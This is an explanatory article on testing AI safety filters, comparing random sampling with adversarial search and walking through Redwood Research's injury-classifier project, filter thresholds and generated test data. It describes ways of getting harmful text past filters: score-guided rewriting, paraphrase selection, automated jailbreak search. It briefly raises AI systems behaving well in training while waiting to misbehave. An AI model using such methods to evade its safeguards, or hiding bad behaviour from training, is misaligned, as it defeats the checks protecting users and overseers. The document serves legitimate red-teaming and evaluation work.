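# Testing safety filters with inputs sampled from generative models

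## What safety filters do and how a generator can test them

A safety filter is a classifier that scores a piece of text or an image for harm and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators run these filters around their main models to stop content such as threats, weapon instructions and abusive images. All filters make mistakes. A tester can look for them by running the filter on a fixed collection of examples with known answers, but that covers only what somebody has already collected. A tester can also use a generator (a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image model) to produce thousands of new inputs of a chosen kind, then run the filter on them and ask people which decisions were wrong.

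### From an input to a score

OpenAI gives developers a free filter. Its documentation page, *Moderation*, lists thirteen categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. For each category, the filter returns a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the model is more confident that the input belongs in that category. In one example on the page, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the filter flags it only for violence. Seven of the thirteen categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text, and according to the documentation, an image sent without text scores 0 in them, whatever it shows.

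A neural network produces the number in one of two ways. Some filters end in a small scoring layer. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one called ResponseGuard, which judges a chatbot's answer together with the user's request and any accompanying image. The network condenses these inputs into a list of numbers, h. The scoring layer g turns h into a single score, which the logistic function σ converts to a probability of harm between 0 and 1, p = σ(g(h)).

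Other filters are language models that write their verdict as text. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. The probability that the model assigns to its first output token (a word or piece of a word) can serve as a score, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

After that comes a comparison. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write it, in slightly simplified form, as

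d = 1 if p(unsafe | x) ≥ η, and d = 0 otherwise,

where x is the input, η is the threshold, 1 means block and 0 means release. The inputs whose score equals η exactly make up the filter's decision boundary. An input that scores close to η is a near-boundary input.

### What the threshold trades

Here are four invented messages, with invented scores, for a filter that should stop threats and blocks at 0.5.

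| Message | In truth | Score | Filter's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know where you live and tonight I'm coming to hurt you." | harmful | 0.97 | block | correct |
| "Nice school your daughter goes to. Shame if she never got home." | harmful | 0.12 | pass | miss |
| "This hill will kill me, and then I'm going to murder a pizza." | harmless | 0.71 | block | false alarm |
| "What time does the library close on Friday?" | harmless | 0.01 | pass | correct |

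A miss is a harmful input that the filter lets through (a false negative), and a false alarm is a harmless input that it blocks (a false positive). Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would block the veiled threat, but also every harmless message that scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Raising it to 0.8 would let the pizza joke through but miss more real threats. No threshold gets all four messages right, because the joke scores higher than the threat. Only a better filter would fix that ranking.

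The same filter can rank texts more accurately in one category than in another. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores from the filter's 2024 release, on a scale where 1 means that every harmful text ranks above every harmless one. The filter scored 0.950 on sexual content and 0.637 on threatening harassment, the lowest of the thirteen categories.

In Na's measurements, ResponseGuard with a threshold of 0.5 stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, but it also cut off 28.5% of harmless ones. If 10 answers in every 1,000 were harmful, a filter with those rates would stop nine or ten of them and interrupt about 282 harmless answers. Na chose that threshold to stop harmful answers early, and notes that a product that can tolerate few false alarms would have to detect fewer harmful answers.

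Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead began by fixing the rate of false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several filters so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models, and then had testers look for what got through. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

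Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5, which is an arbitrary value. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which presents a test set of prompts and answers in English and Southeast Asian languages, compares thresholds for two widely used filters, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. Both had their highest F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. F1 combines the share of a filter's blocks that are correct with the share of harmful inputs it blocks.

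A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten inputs with that score are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison, but their probabilities were less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's. In an extreme case, Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a filter that writes out its reasoning before the verdict were at zero or one. Moving such a filter's threshold has very little effect, and a tester looking for inputs near the boundary will find hardly any, even if the filter makes many mistakes.

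### Where filters sit

A filter can check what goes into a model, what comes out, or both. NVIDIA's catalogue page for Llama Guard 4, the 2025 successor to Llama Guard 3, describes all three arrangements. Anthropic released its Claude Fable models in 2026. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, their filters check every user request and whatever else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. They can also stop an answer partway through. A blocked request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, so "blocked" often means that the user gets a weaker answer.

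Filters can also run in a third place, on the content that users upload. OpenAI checks uploads with a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn to detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet. In a letter about its video generator Sora, which the office of US Senator Jeanne Shaheen published, OpenAI called its classifiers "particularly conservative" for uploaded images and videos, meaning that it accepted more false alarms there.

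A filter's position in the system determines what a generator must produce to test it. Testing a prompt filter takes prompts, testing an answer filter takes answers, often with the request attached, and testing an upload filter takes images that could pass for users' photographs. Filters also make different mistakes on answers. OpenAI warns developers that a polite refusal can trigger a flag merely because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses.

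### The filter's boundary and the line people draw

The "in truth" column in the table above gives each input's reference label, which is the correct answer. Human labellers normally set these labels using a written definition. The line they draw between harmful and harmless inputs does not depend on the filter, and the filter's decision boundary can lie some distance from it.

Some filters block harmless questions deliberately. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Its later announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), describes a "safety margin" of questions that the filter blocks even though they are very likely benign. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which moved the boundary closer to the dangerous material and cut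 the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. A student's question inside the old margin would ordinarily count as a false alarm, but the filter was working as intended, so Anthropic would have learned little from a test that found a thousand such questions.

People also disagree about what is safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons why labellers disagree. They may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's question instead of the answer. The written policy may be vague, as when a ban on offensive language leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. Or the labellers may hold different values, in which case rewording the policy won't resolve the disagreement. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, for example, some labellers considered criticism of Thailand's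 royal family safe and others considered it unsafe. The benchmark labels items without a clear majority "sensitive". The three filters tested on these items all tended to score them as clearly safe or clearly harmful, rather than in the middle of the range.

Different groups of labellers also define "unsafe" differently, which can greatly change how accurate a filter appears. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a filter that classifies inputs as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial inputs as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. On Aegis, a public set of labelled prompts, the largest version reached an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a set that OpenAI had labelled, the same model did better in loose mode, with 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. A filter's error rate is therefore hard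 to interpret without knowing whose definition the reference labels follow.

### Drawing inputs from a generator

Mathematically, a conditional generator is a probability distribution p(x | c) over inputs x given a condition c. The condition specifies what to generate, and can be a class label such as "dog", a written prompt, or a few example sentences to imitate. Sampling means drawing an x at random from this distribution. Two draws under the same condition normally differ, and high-probability kinds of input appear often.

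A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the condition c and the tokens so far, and samples one. The probability of the whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …, so a tester with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce any given text. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities at each step. Messages sampled at a low temperature are much alike, and raising it adds variety but eventually produces nonsense.

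A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces an image in a single step. Its generator network turns a latent code z, a vector of random numbers, into an image g(z). During training, a second network learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to make that harder. Developers can control the content by also giving the generator a class label y, so that it produces g(z, y), and by adding a classifier during training that checks whether the image matches the label. Keeping y fixed and drawing a new z should then give another image of the same class. Unlike a language model, a GAN provides no direct way to calculate how probable a given image was.

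Diffusion models, the third kind, also start from random numbers but take many steps to produce an image. In training, the developers add noise to real images, from a little up to so much that nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. The condition, usually a text prompt, enters the network at every step. Because the image forms gradually, a second model's score or gradient can steer it along the way, which is called guidance. Guidance can, for example, steer generation towards images that a filter would score close to its threshold.

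### Errors with no original

Much research on fooling classifiers starts from an existing image and changes it very slightly. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defined both this practice and a broader one that needs no original image. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for an image x, and let o(x) be the answer of an "oracle", which in practice means human judgement. o(x) is defined only for images that look realistic to people.

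A *perturbation-based adversarial example* is an image x for which the test set contains some image x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x). In other words, x differs from x′ by at most a small amount ε, and people would give both images the same label o(x), but the classifier f labels x′ correctly and x incorrectly.

An *unrestricted adversarial example* is any realistic image x with o(x) ≠ f(x).

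The first set lies inside the second. Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with a stop sign. An attacker can put stickers on an existing sign, or can make a new sign in a different font and a smaller size that drivers still recognise but a car's classifier does not. For a safety filter, f is "block" or "pass" and o is "harmful" or "harmless", so every miss and every false alarm on a realistic input counts as an unrestricted adversarial example. The definition doesn't require an adversary, so errors found by random sampling count too.

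The small-change rule also supplied the label for x. Someone had already labelled x′, and if x differs from it by only a few faint specks, the tester can assume that o(x) = o(x′) without asking anyone. A newly generated image has no x′, so the tester has only the condition given to the generator. A generator conditioned on the digit 7 may produce an image that people read as a 1, which is why Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to label the images from their own attack.

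The assumption was already shaky for text, because changing one word can reverse the label. The Qwen Team trained its filter on matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". So for generated inputs of either kind, somebody has to look at x and supply o(x).

### The test loop

The test itself takes five steps. The numbers here are invented and continue the example of the threat filter.

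1. **Choose a condition.** The tester prompts a language model for messages that threaten a neighbour without using any violent word.
2. **Sample.** The tester draws 1,000 messages from p(x | c).
3. **Score.** The filter scores all of them, blocks 690 and passes 310.
4. **Label.** People who have not seen the scores read the messages under a written definition of a threat. They find 900 threats. The other 100 are merely grumpy notes about parking.
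5. **Count.** Of the 310 messages that passed, 243 were threats, so the filter missed 243 of 900, or 27%. It also blocked 33 of the 100 parking notes. Had the tester skipped the labelling and taken the condition as the label, the count would have been 310 misses and no false alarms.

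## Choosing between sampling and adversarial search

The tester in the example above drew 1,000 messages at random, counted the threats that passed and calculated a miss rate of 27%. The tester could also have taken one threat that the filter blocks, changed a word, checked the score, kept the change if the score fell, and repeated this until the message passed. In this second method, called adversarial search, the tester optimises an input, by program or by hand, until the filter gets it wrong.

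Testers can use sampling to learn how often and in what ways the filter fails on plausible inputs, and adversarial search to learn whether any failure exists. One harmful message that passes the filter proves that a failure exists, but a search that finds nothing does not rule failures out, since someone more patient or inventive might still find one.

Sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) considers systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. A developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but the system could later produce hundreds of millions. If it fails once in every 10 million outputs, a sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of containing a failure, while 300 million outputs would contain about 30.

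### One formula for both methods

Sampling and search are the two ends of one family of methods. As before, p(x | c) is the probability that the generator produces x under the condition c. Let r(x) be a reward, a number that is higher the more the tester wants to see x, and let b be a number that sets how strongly the reward counts. The tester then draws inputs from

q(x) = p(x | c) · exp(b · r(x)) / Z,

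where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With b = 0 the exponential equals 1 for every input, and q is the generator's own distribution, so this is plain sampling. As b grows, inputs with a high reward crowd out the rest. Take two texts that the generator is equally likely to write, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. At b = 5, the first is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the second. At a very large b, practically all the probability sits on the input with the highest reward of any that the generator can produce. Finding that input is what a search tries to do.

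The reward depends on what the tester is after. Write s(x) for the filter's score, with η as the threshold again.

- For misses, r(x) = 1 if x is a miss and 0 otherwise.
- For near-boundary inputs, r(x) = −|s(x) − η|, which is highest at the threshold and falls away on both sides.
- For the harmful text that the filter is most wrong about, r(x) = −s(x), with harmless texts left out.

With the miss reward, every miss gets the same factor e^b, so raising b makes misses more frequent among the texts drawn but keeps them a representative sample of the misses the generator can produce. If the filter misses a share m of harmful texts, misses make up m·e^b / (m·e^b + 1 − m) of the harmful texts drawn. For m = 0.645%, that is 49% at b = 5 and 99% at b = 10. With −s(x) as the reward, raising b also favours lower-scoring misses over others, and as b grows without limit, only the lowest-scoring text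 is left.

Searchers nearly always use a graded reward like −s(x), even though it distorts the mix. The miss reward needs a person to label every candidate, and it doesn't show which edits are helping. Without that information, a search can fail completely. Daniel Filan, interviewing the Redwood paper's lead author, Daniel Ziegler, gives the extreme example of a model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a kind of digital fingerprint, begins with 80 zeros (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*). About one input in 10²⁴ meets that condition, so nobody will find one by sampling. Changing one letter scrambles the whole hash, so edits can't bring the searcher closer either.

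The simplest way to draw from q is to sample from p and discard most of the results, keeping each x with probability exp(b · (r(x) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward. For near-boundary inputs, the reward depends only on the filter, so people need to label only the texts that are kept. However, a larger b means generating more texts for each one kept. Editing a text step by step avoids this waste, but the results also depend on the starting text and the edits tried, and they no longer follow q exactly.

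A developer can also train a language model to write the failures. Training on the reward alone pulls the model towards whatever scores best, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q′‖p), which is zero when the trained model's distribution q′ equals p and grows as they part. The aim is then to maximise

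b · E[r(x)] − KL(q′‖p),

where E[r(x)] is the average reward of the trained model's texts. Writing out the divergence shows that this expression equals log Z − KL(q′‖q). Since a divergence is never negative, the maximum comes when q′ = q, the distribution above. A weak penalty therefore amounts to a large b, and training of this kind is a search that stops somewhere short of the single worst input.

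### What each method finds

Suppose a generator writes three kinds of threats (all the figures here are invented). Most are explicit, and some are indirect, like the remark about the daughter's school in the earlier table. One in a thousand is worded as a horoscope, and the filter usually misses these.

| Kind | Share of harmful texts | Filter's miss rate | Misses per 100,000 texts | Share of all misses |
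|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 14% |
| Indirect | 9.9% | 5% | 495 | 77% |
| Horoscope | 0.1% | 60% | 60 | 9% |
| All | 100% | 0.645% | 645 | 100% |

The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.099 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.00645. A tester who samples and labels 1,000 of these texts can expect six or seven misses, about five of them indirect. There is a 55% chance that the sample contains no missed horoscopes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need about 5,000 texts.

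If a searcher notices which kinds of text tend to get past the filter and concentrates on them, the reward of a text in the formula is the miss rate of its kind: 0.001 for an explicit threat, 0.05 for an indirect one and 0.6 for a horoscope.

| b | Horoscopes among texts drawn | Texts that the filter misses | Horoscopes among misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.645% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 62% |
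| 10 | 27% | 17% | 96% |
| 20 | 99% | 60% | over 99.9% |

At b = 20, the search returns almost nothing but horoscopes, and 60% of the texts it returns get past the filter. Treating that figure as the filter's miss rate would overstate the rate by a factor of 92. The indirect threats, which cause most of the misses under plain sampling, are almost absent from the results.

The two testers would therefore lead the developer to fix different things. Fixing the horoscopes completely would lower the overall miss rate only from 0.645% to 0.585%, while fixing the indirect threats would lower it to 0.15%. If most of the filter's inputs come from people losing their temper, fixing the indirect threats is clearly worth more, provided that the generator's proportions resemble those of the real inputs. But someone who wants to get a threat through and knows about the horoscope weakness needs fewer than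 two attempts on average, and fixing every indirect threat would not slow that person down.

Raising b cannot reveal a kind of text that the generator never writes, because its probability under p is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. A person searching by hand can still try such text, which is one reason developers still pay people to attack their filters.

### Redwood's injury filter

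An early project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used both methods on the same filters (Ziegler et al., 2022). The researchers chose a deliberately simple task. A language model added a fourth sentence to three sentences of fan fiction, and a filter had to block the new sentence if it introduced an injury. The written definition of injury covered anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters, which is small by today's standards.

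The team could set the threshold very low because a story can continue in many ways, so if the filter blocked one sentence, the generator wrote another. They lowered the threshold as far as they could before readers began to prefer unfiltered sentences, which put it at a score of around 0.2%. At that setting the filter blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, a false alarm rate that would be acceptable in few other filters, but the stories lost hardly any quality.

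For the sampling test, Ziegler and colleagues drew 100,033 new story snippets, each with a sentence from the generator. Two people labelled every snippet, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injuries. Each of the four versions of the filter tested on this set missed two or three of those injuries.

All these misses came from only four different snippets, and the team judged just one of them to be clearly injurious. The final filter caught that one, so it let through no clear injury in the random sample. Its two misses were a remark that a man hadn't looked so good the last time, which might have meant that he was drunk, and a mention of someone's "past life", which implied a death.

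For the adversarial search, the team hired contractors to rewrite injurious snippets until they passed the filter, and gave them a tool that showed the filter's score after every change. Clicking on a word brought up a list of plausible replacements from a second language model, with the ones that lowered the score most at the top. The tool also highlighted the words that most affected the score, which it worked out from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a word's numerical representation changes. Once a rewrite scored below the threshold, the contractor could submit it, and other contractors checked that it still described an injury.

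With this tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find an input that the original filter missed. Without the tool, but with the score still on screen, they took 20 minutes. The team then retrained the filter on examples from earlier rounds of attack, including hand-written snippets, machine-made paraphrases and rewrites from the tool. After that, finding a miss took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without.

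This change did not appear in the random sample, where the original and retrained filters each missed two of the 2,447 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that 100,000 snippets were far too few to tell the versions apart, noting that their best and worst filters differed by a single miss. They also built a separate estimator of how often the generator and filter together would let an injury through.

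Finding a miss took far more labour by sampling than by adversarial search. The readers found two misses in 100,033 snippets, each read at least twice, which comes to about 100,000 readings per miss. At ten seconds a reading, that is roughly 280 hours, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor with the tool. Reading only the snippets that passed the filter would have saved about a quarter of that time. But sampling also gave an estimate of how often the filter misses an injury in ordinary use, which the contractors could not provide.

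Minutes per miss is a less stable measure than a miss rate, because it depends on who is searching. According to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a member of the team later found a blatant failure after around 40 minutes with the tool. In the text, a couple are admiring flowers in a garden, and the next sentence begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", then continues with a jumbled list of patrol vehicles, watercraft and secret movements. The filter put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. The paper prints a close variant, in which the man's heart explodes, and gives the time as about an hour.

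It seems very unlikely that a fan-fiction model would write that sentence by chance, and a sample many times larger would almost certainly have missed it too. The team had considered excluding such failures by restricting attackers to sentences that the generator would plausibly write. Ziegler told Filan that it decided against this partly because contractors would have found the extra rule confusing, and partly because a generator trying to get something past the filter would not keep to its usual phrasing. He imagined being the generator and asked how hard it would be to sneak something through. When a filter checks users' messages, the user is in that position, and some users do try to get things past it.

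Ziegler also wanted both measures for a more speculative reason. An AI system might behave well in training while waiting for a chance to misbehave. Such a system might wait for a situation that looked clearly different from training, and searching for failures under unusual inputs is a rough test for that. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably go unnoticed in training but would eventually fail in wide use. Only a very low measured failure rate would be evidence against this random misbehavior.

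### Why the contractors' finds were borderline

Most of the examples the contractors found were much less dramatic than exploding eyes. In one snippet, John tells Sara that if he manages to wound a man, he will text her something about the weather. The next sentence is a text message about snow. An attentive reader will conclude that somebody got hurt, but the sentence never mentions an injury.

Redwood Research blames its own instructions. It had told the contractors to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. The score generally falls as an injury becomes fainter, so the easiest way to lower it is to make the injury fainter until readers would only just consider the snippet harmful.

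Labellers found the adversarial snippets less clear, disagreeing on about 10.2% of them, compared with 0.39% of the random ones. A mix-up with the labelling company also removed the "Unsure" button for the test data, so labellers had to choose yes or no. They labelled many doubtful snippets "Yes", and these counted as misses. Some of the minutes-per-miss figures therefore measure how long it takes to write a snippet that two people will only just agree describes an injury.

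A better reward would include severity. If h(x) is how serious people judge the harm to be, the searcher can aim for a high value of −s(x) + λ·h(x), where λ sets how much severity counts. A text that barely qualifies as harmful then earns little, even if s(x) is very low. Redwood Research similarly concluded that it should have rewarded contractors for getting the most egregious injuries they could past the filter, and improved the tool to help them do so.

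Sampling near the threshold has a related problem. If a filter is good, the inputs near its threshold will often be ones that people also find hard to classify, and a tester who collects them will spend a lot of money resolving disagreements over labels. The clear errors are where the filter's boundary differs from the one people would draw. With a cut-off as low as Redwood's, nearly everything just above it is harmless, so a tester sampling there would mostly collect false alarms.

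Many of the contractors also found a simple trick that worked and kept using it. The team updated the filter only once while collecting rewrites with the tool, so an old trick could keep working for a long time. Redwood Research thinks that retraining after many small batches would have blocked each trick sooner and pushed contractors to find new ones. Filan suggested that starting from existing violent snippets may have further limited the variety of rewrites. Ziegler agreed that the contractors had probably not explored the whole space of possible rewrites, and said that they relied on a handful of strategies.

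### Handing the search to a program

The team would have liked to automate all this but lacked a suitable reward. A program can lower the filter's score, but it can't determine whether the text still describes an injury. If the text has become harmless, a low score doesn't count as a miss by the filter.

To find mistakes without anyone having to label the snippets, Ziegler and colleagues trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which the two gave very different answers. At least one classifier then had to be wrong, but often the mistake was a false alarm by one instead of a miss by the other. The snippets also became too similar, a common failure called mode collapse. The team did not pursue the idea far enough to measure the results carefully.

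The paper also argues that this should be difficult, because if a language model could reliably identify where the filter was wrong, developers could extract that knowledge to make a better filter. Filan objected that a model that proposes doubtful cases for people to label adds new information, so it could be useful even if it couldn't label them correctly itself. Ziegler conceded that the argument was "a little bit overstated" and agreed that a model could be good at finding areas where the filter is probably wrong. He still did not expect a model that starts with the same knowledge as the filter to reliably produce failures.

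That condition matters because the testing model often classifies texts more accurately than the filter. A filter has to check every message quickly and with little compute, so developers keep it small. A tester who judges only a few thousand texts can use a much larger model. The better filter implied by the argument may well exist but require too much compute to run on all traffic.

In 2022, Ziegler thought the published automated attacks on text classifiers were rather weak. In 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* demonstrated an automated search that defeated some of the strongest filters companies had deployed.

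### Nonsense that fools both models

A program that searches too hard can end up with texts that mean nothing. Maximising q(x) is the same as maximising its logarithm, which, leaving out a constant, is

log p(x | c) + b · r(x).

The first term favors text to which the generator assigns high probability, which should keep the search close to readable language. The second favors text with a low filter score. With b = 100 and r(x) = −s(x), lowering the score by 0.1 makes up for a text being e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely. The search therefore gives up fluency whenever doing so lowers the filter's score enough.

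Even a smaller b doesn't guarantee readable text, because the generator makes mistakes too. It learned its probabilities from real writing and can be badly wrong about strings that look nothing like it. There are an enormous number of such strings, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If the generator gave far too high a probability to just one in every 10⁶⁰ of them, a program would still have about 10³⁴ to find. Some of these will also get a low score from the filter.

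The search then produces word salad, a string of seemingly random words that the generator wrongly rates as fairly likely and the filter wrongly rates as free of injury. Small generators such as GPT-Neo, which wrote the fan fiction in Redwood's project, are especially prone to this when the tester has not chosen the cut-off carefully. Ordinary sampling from the same generator seldom produces such strings, because each one is still improbable in absolute terms and together they make up only a small part of p. A search finds them because it selects for strings on which both models err.

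A person editing with a rewriting tool can also drift toward unnatural text. Ziegler and colleagues print the log of one attack, which begins with a sentence about having to search through more than a hundred bodies in a building. The filter scored it at 0.67. After fifteen minutes and many suggested replacements, the score was 0.066. A manual addition raised it to 0.11, further replacements lowered it to 0.0059, and another manual edit raised it to 0.072. After 23 minutes it was 0.002, just low enough to pass. During the edits, the speaker had started "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that maze". A reader can still work out that there are bodies in the maze, but nobody would have written the sentence that way except to lower its score.

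Word salad matters little when testing a filter meant to stop injuries in stories, because a meaningless string can't describe an injury. A tester can remove most of it by scoring every candidate with a second, larger generator and discarding those to which it assigns very low probability. Human labelers can discard the rest. A filter on a chatbot's input is harder to test, because the chatbot might act on a string that looks like rubbish to a person. The tester therefore has to check what the chatbot does with such a string before discarding it.

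### Which one to use

| | Sampling | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Texts are cheap, labels are not: about 100,000 readings per miss in Redwood's test | 13 to 44 minutes of a contractor's time per miss in the same project, plus checking |
| Access needed | The filter's decisions; scores too for near-boundary inputs | Works best with scores, and sometimes gradients, over many attempts |
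| Realism | As good as the generator's | Tends to fall as the search goes on |
| Diversity | Follows the generator's own proportions | Often low, because searchers reuse what works |

For testers outside the company, the choice often depends on how much access they have to the filter. Redwood's contractors could see the score change after every edit, and their tool used the filter's internals to choose which words to highlight. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores to anyone who uses it. A chatbot customer usually sees only whether an answer came back, which is enough to count errors in a sample but makes it much harder to tell whether an edit has helped.

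The choice mainly depends on who will send the inputs and how much harm one failure could do. False alarms mostly happen to people who aren't trying to cause them, so sampling is a good way to test for them. Misses can come from careless users or determined ones. Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers for false alarms by sampling and for misses by adversarial search. A company that filters insults on a forum can tolerate an occasional miss and will mainly want to know the miss rate. For a filter against weapon instructions, a low miss rate offers little protection once somebody has found a wording that works and posted it online.

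The methods also work well in sequence, with adversarial search finding a weakness and sampling measuring it. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 threats would probably not have revealed that the filter misses threats worded as horoscopes, but somebody attacking the filter by hand might have found this in an afternoon. The tester could then prompt the generator for 200 such threats and find that about 120 get past the filter, a miss rate of about 60%. To learn how often real users write threats this way, the tester would need a sample of real messages.

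## Sampling test texts with language models

A tester can get test texts from a language model in four ways, listed here from least to most effort: showing the model a few example sentences, generating many texts and keeping those that the filter passes, using the filter's score to guide the choice of each word, and training the model to write texts that the filter gets wrong. The more elaborate methods usually find more failures per text that people have to read. They also push the generator harder to get past the filter, which it can do by making the harm fainter, as Redwood's contractors did.

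### Prompting with example sentences

Around 2022, many filters for hateful text crudely associated minorities with hate. They blocked harmless sentences that mentioned a minority and passed hateful ones that avoided slurs. To collect sentences of both kinds, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate *TOXIGEN*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. About half were meant to be toxic, and 98.2% contained no profanity or slurs.

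Each prompt listed five example sentences, one per line after a hyphen, and ended with a lone hyphen. GPT-3 continued the list with a sixth sentence, and generation stopped at the next line break. For every new statement, the program drew another five examples at random from a pool of 20 to 50. Each group had one toxic pool and one harmless pool. The team took its first toxic examples from hate forums and Reddit, and its first harmless ones from blogs and news articles. It then had GPT-3 continue these examples and filled the pools with the best results.

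The tester's main choice here is which examples to show the model, because it imitates them. It imitates harmful text less reliably. Labellers read 8,960 of the generated statements. Among those produced by prompting alone, they judged 90% of the statements from harmless examples to be harmless, but only 58% of those from toxic examples to be toxic.

Repetition is another problem. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write harmful replies to Reddit threads. When they sampled 100 replies to the same thread, most were very similar. They then gave the model a different persona for each reply. Each persona combined an invented user profile (a biography, interests, favourite forums) with a randomly chosen way of causing trouble, described in a sentence and illustrated with examples. Across 3,000 replies from Llama 3.1 70B, adding personas increased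 the vocabulary from 4,044 to 6,776 words.

Four filters, including OpenAI's moderation service and two early versions of Llama Guard, detected an average of 13.5% of the persona replies written as trolling, even with the threshold lowered to 0.2. Most filters' policies don't include trolling as a category, so this figure partly reflects a difference in definitions. Comparing the replies with existing sets of comments is more informative, because the same mismatch affects both. The filters detected 24.2% and 28.7% of the comments in two existing sets of trolling. When the personas were based on the categories of an existing set of abusive comments, the filters detected 31.1% of the generated replies and 63.2% of the comments in that set.

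Many current models refuse to write harmful text, and refusals can ruin a sample without stopping the sampling program. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o for abusive replies without a persona, its 3,000 outputs used only 152 different words, mostly because it kept refusing, compared with 2,152 when it was given personas. In *CHILLGuard*, which presents a filter for Chinese text, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by generating harmful prompts with a version of Mistral modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

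To look for false alarms, a tester needs harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter from the company Astroware AI. Its developers divided harm into very narrow subcategories and generated a harmless twin for each harmful text. The twin keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the intent, such as by turning a request for malware into a question about defending against it. The developers used the pairs for training, but a tester could also use such pairs, because a filter that reacts mainly to vocabulary will give both texts similar scores.

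A harmless twin can still be an easy test. *Membrane* (2026) reports that three annotators checked 100 generated counterparts to the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and none was judged harmful by a majority. But the annotators also rated how harmful the requests looked, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was only 1.23. Requests that look so innocent will trigger few false alarms, even in a filter that often overreacts to alarming words.

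### Keeping what the filter passes

A tester looking only for misses can generate many texts that are supposed to be harmful, run the filter on all of them, and have people read only those the filter let through.

Redwood's injury project used this method to enlarge its collection of hand-written attacks. Ziegler and colleagues showed GPT-3 a few examples of paraphrasing and asked it to paraphrase each snippet that contractors had written to fool the filter. They discarded every paraphrase that the filter blocked and kept sampling until each snippet had 5 to 10 that passed, which labellers then read. The table uses the training sets to compare the results with those of the project's other attacks. The last column is the product of the two before it.

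| Source | Snippets | Labelled injurious | Injurious snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | about 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases that passed | 12,514 | 21% | about 2,600 |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | about 3,000 |

Only 21% of the paraphrases were misses, although people wrote the original snippets as attacks. One reason is that labellers found an injury in only 46% of the originals. If paraphrasing rarely added an injury, about 46% of the paraphrases of injurious snippets must have kept theirs (0.21 / 0.46 ≈ 0.46).

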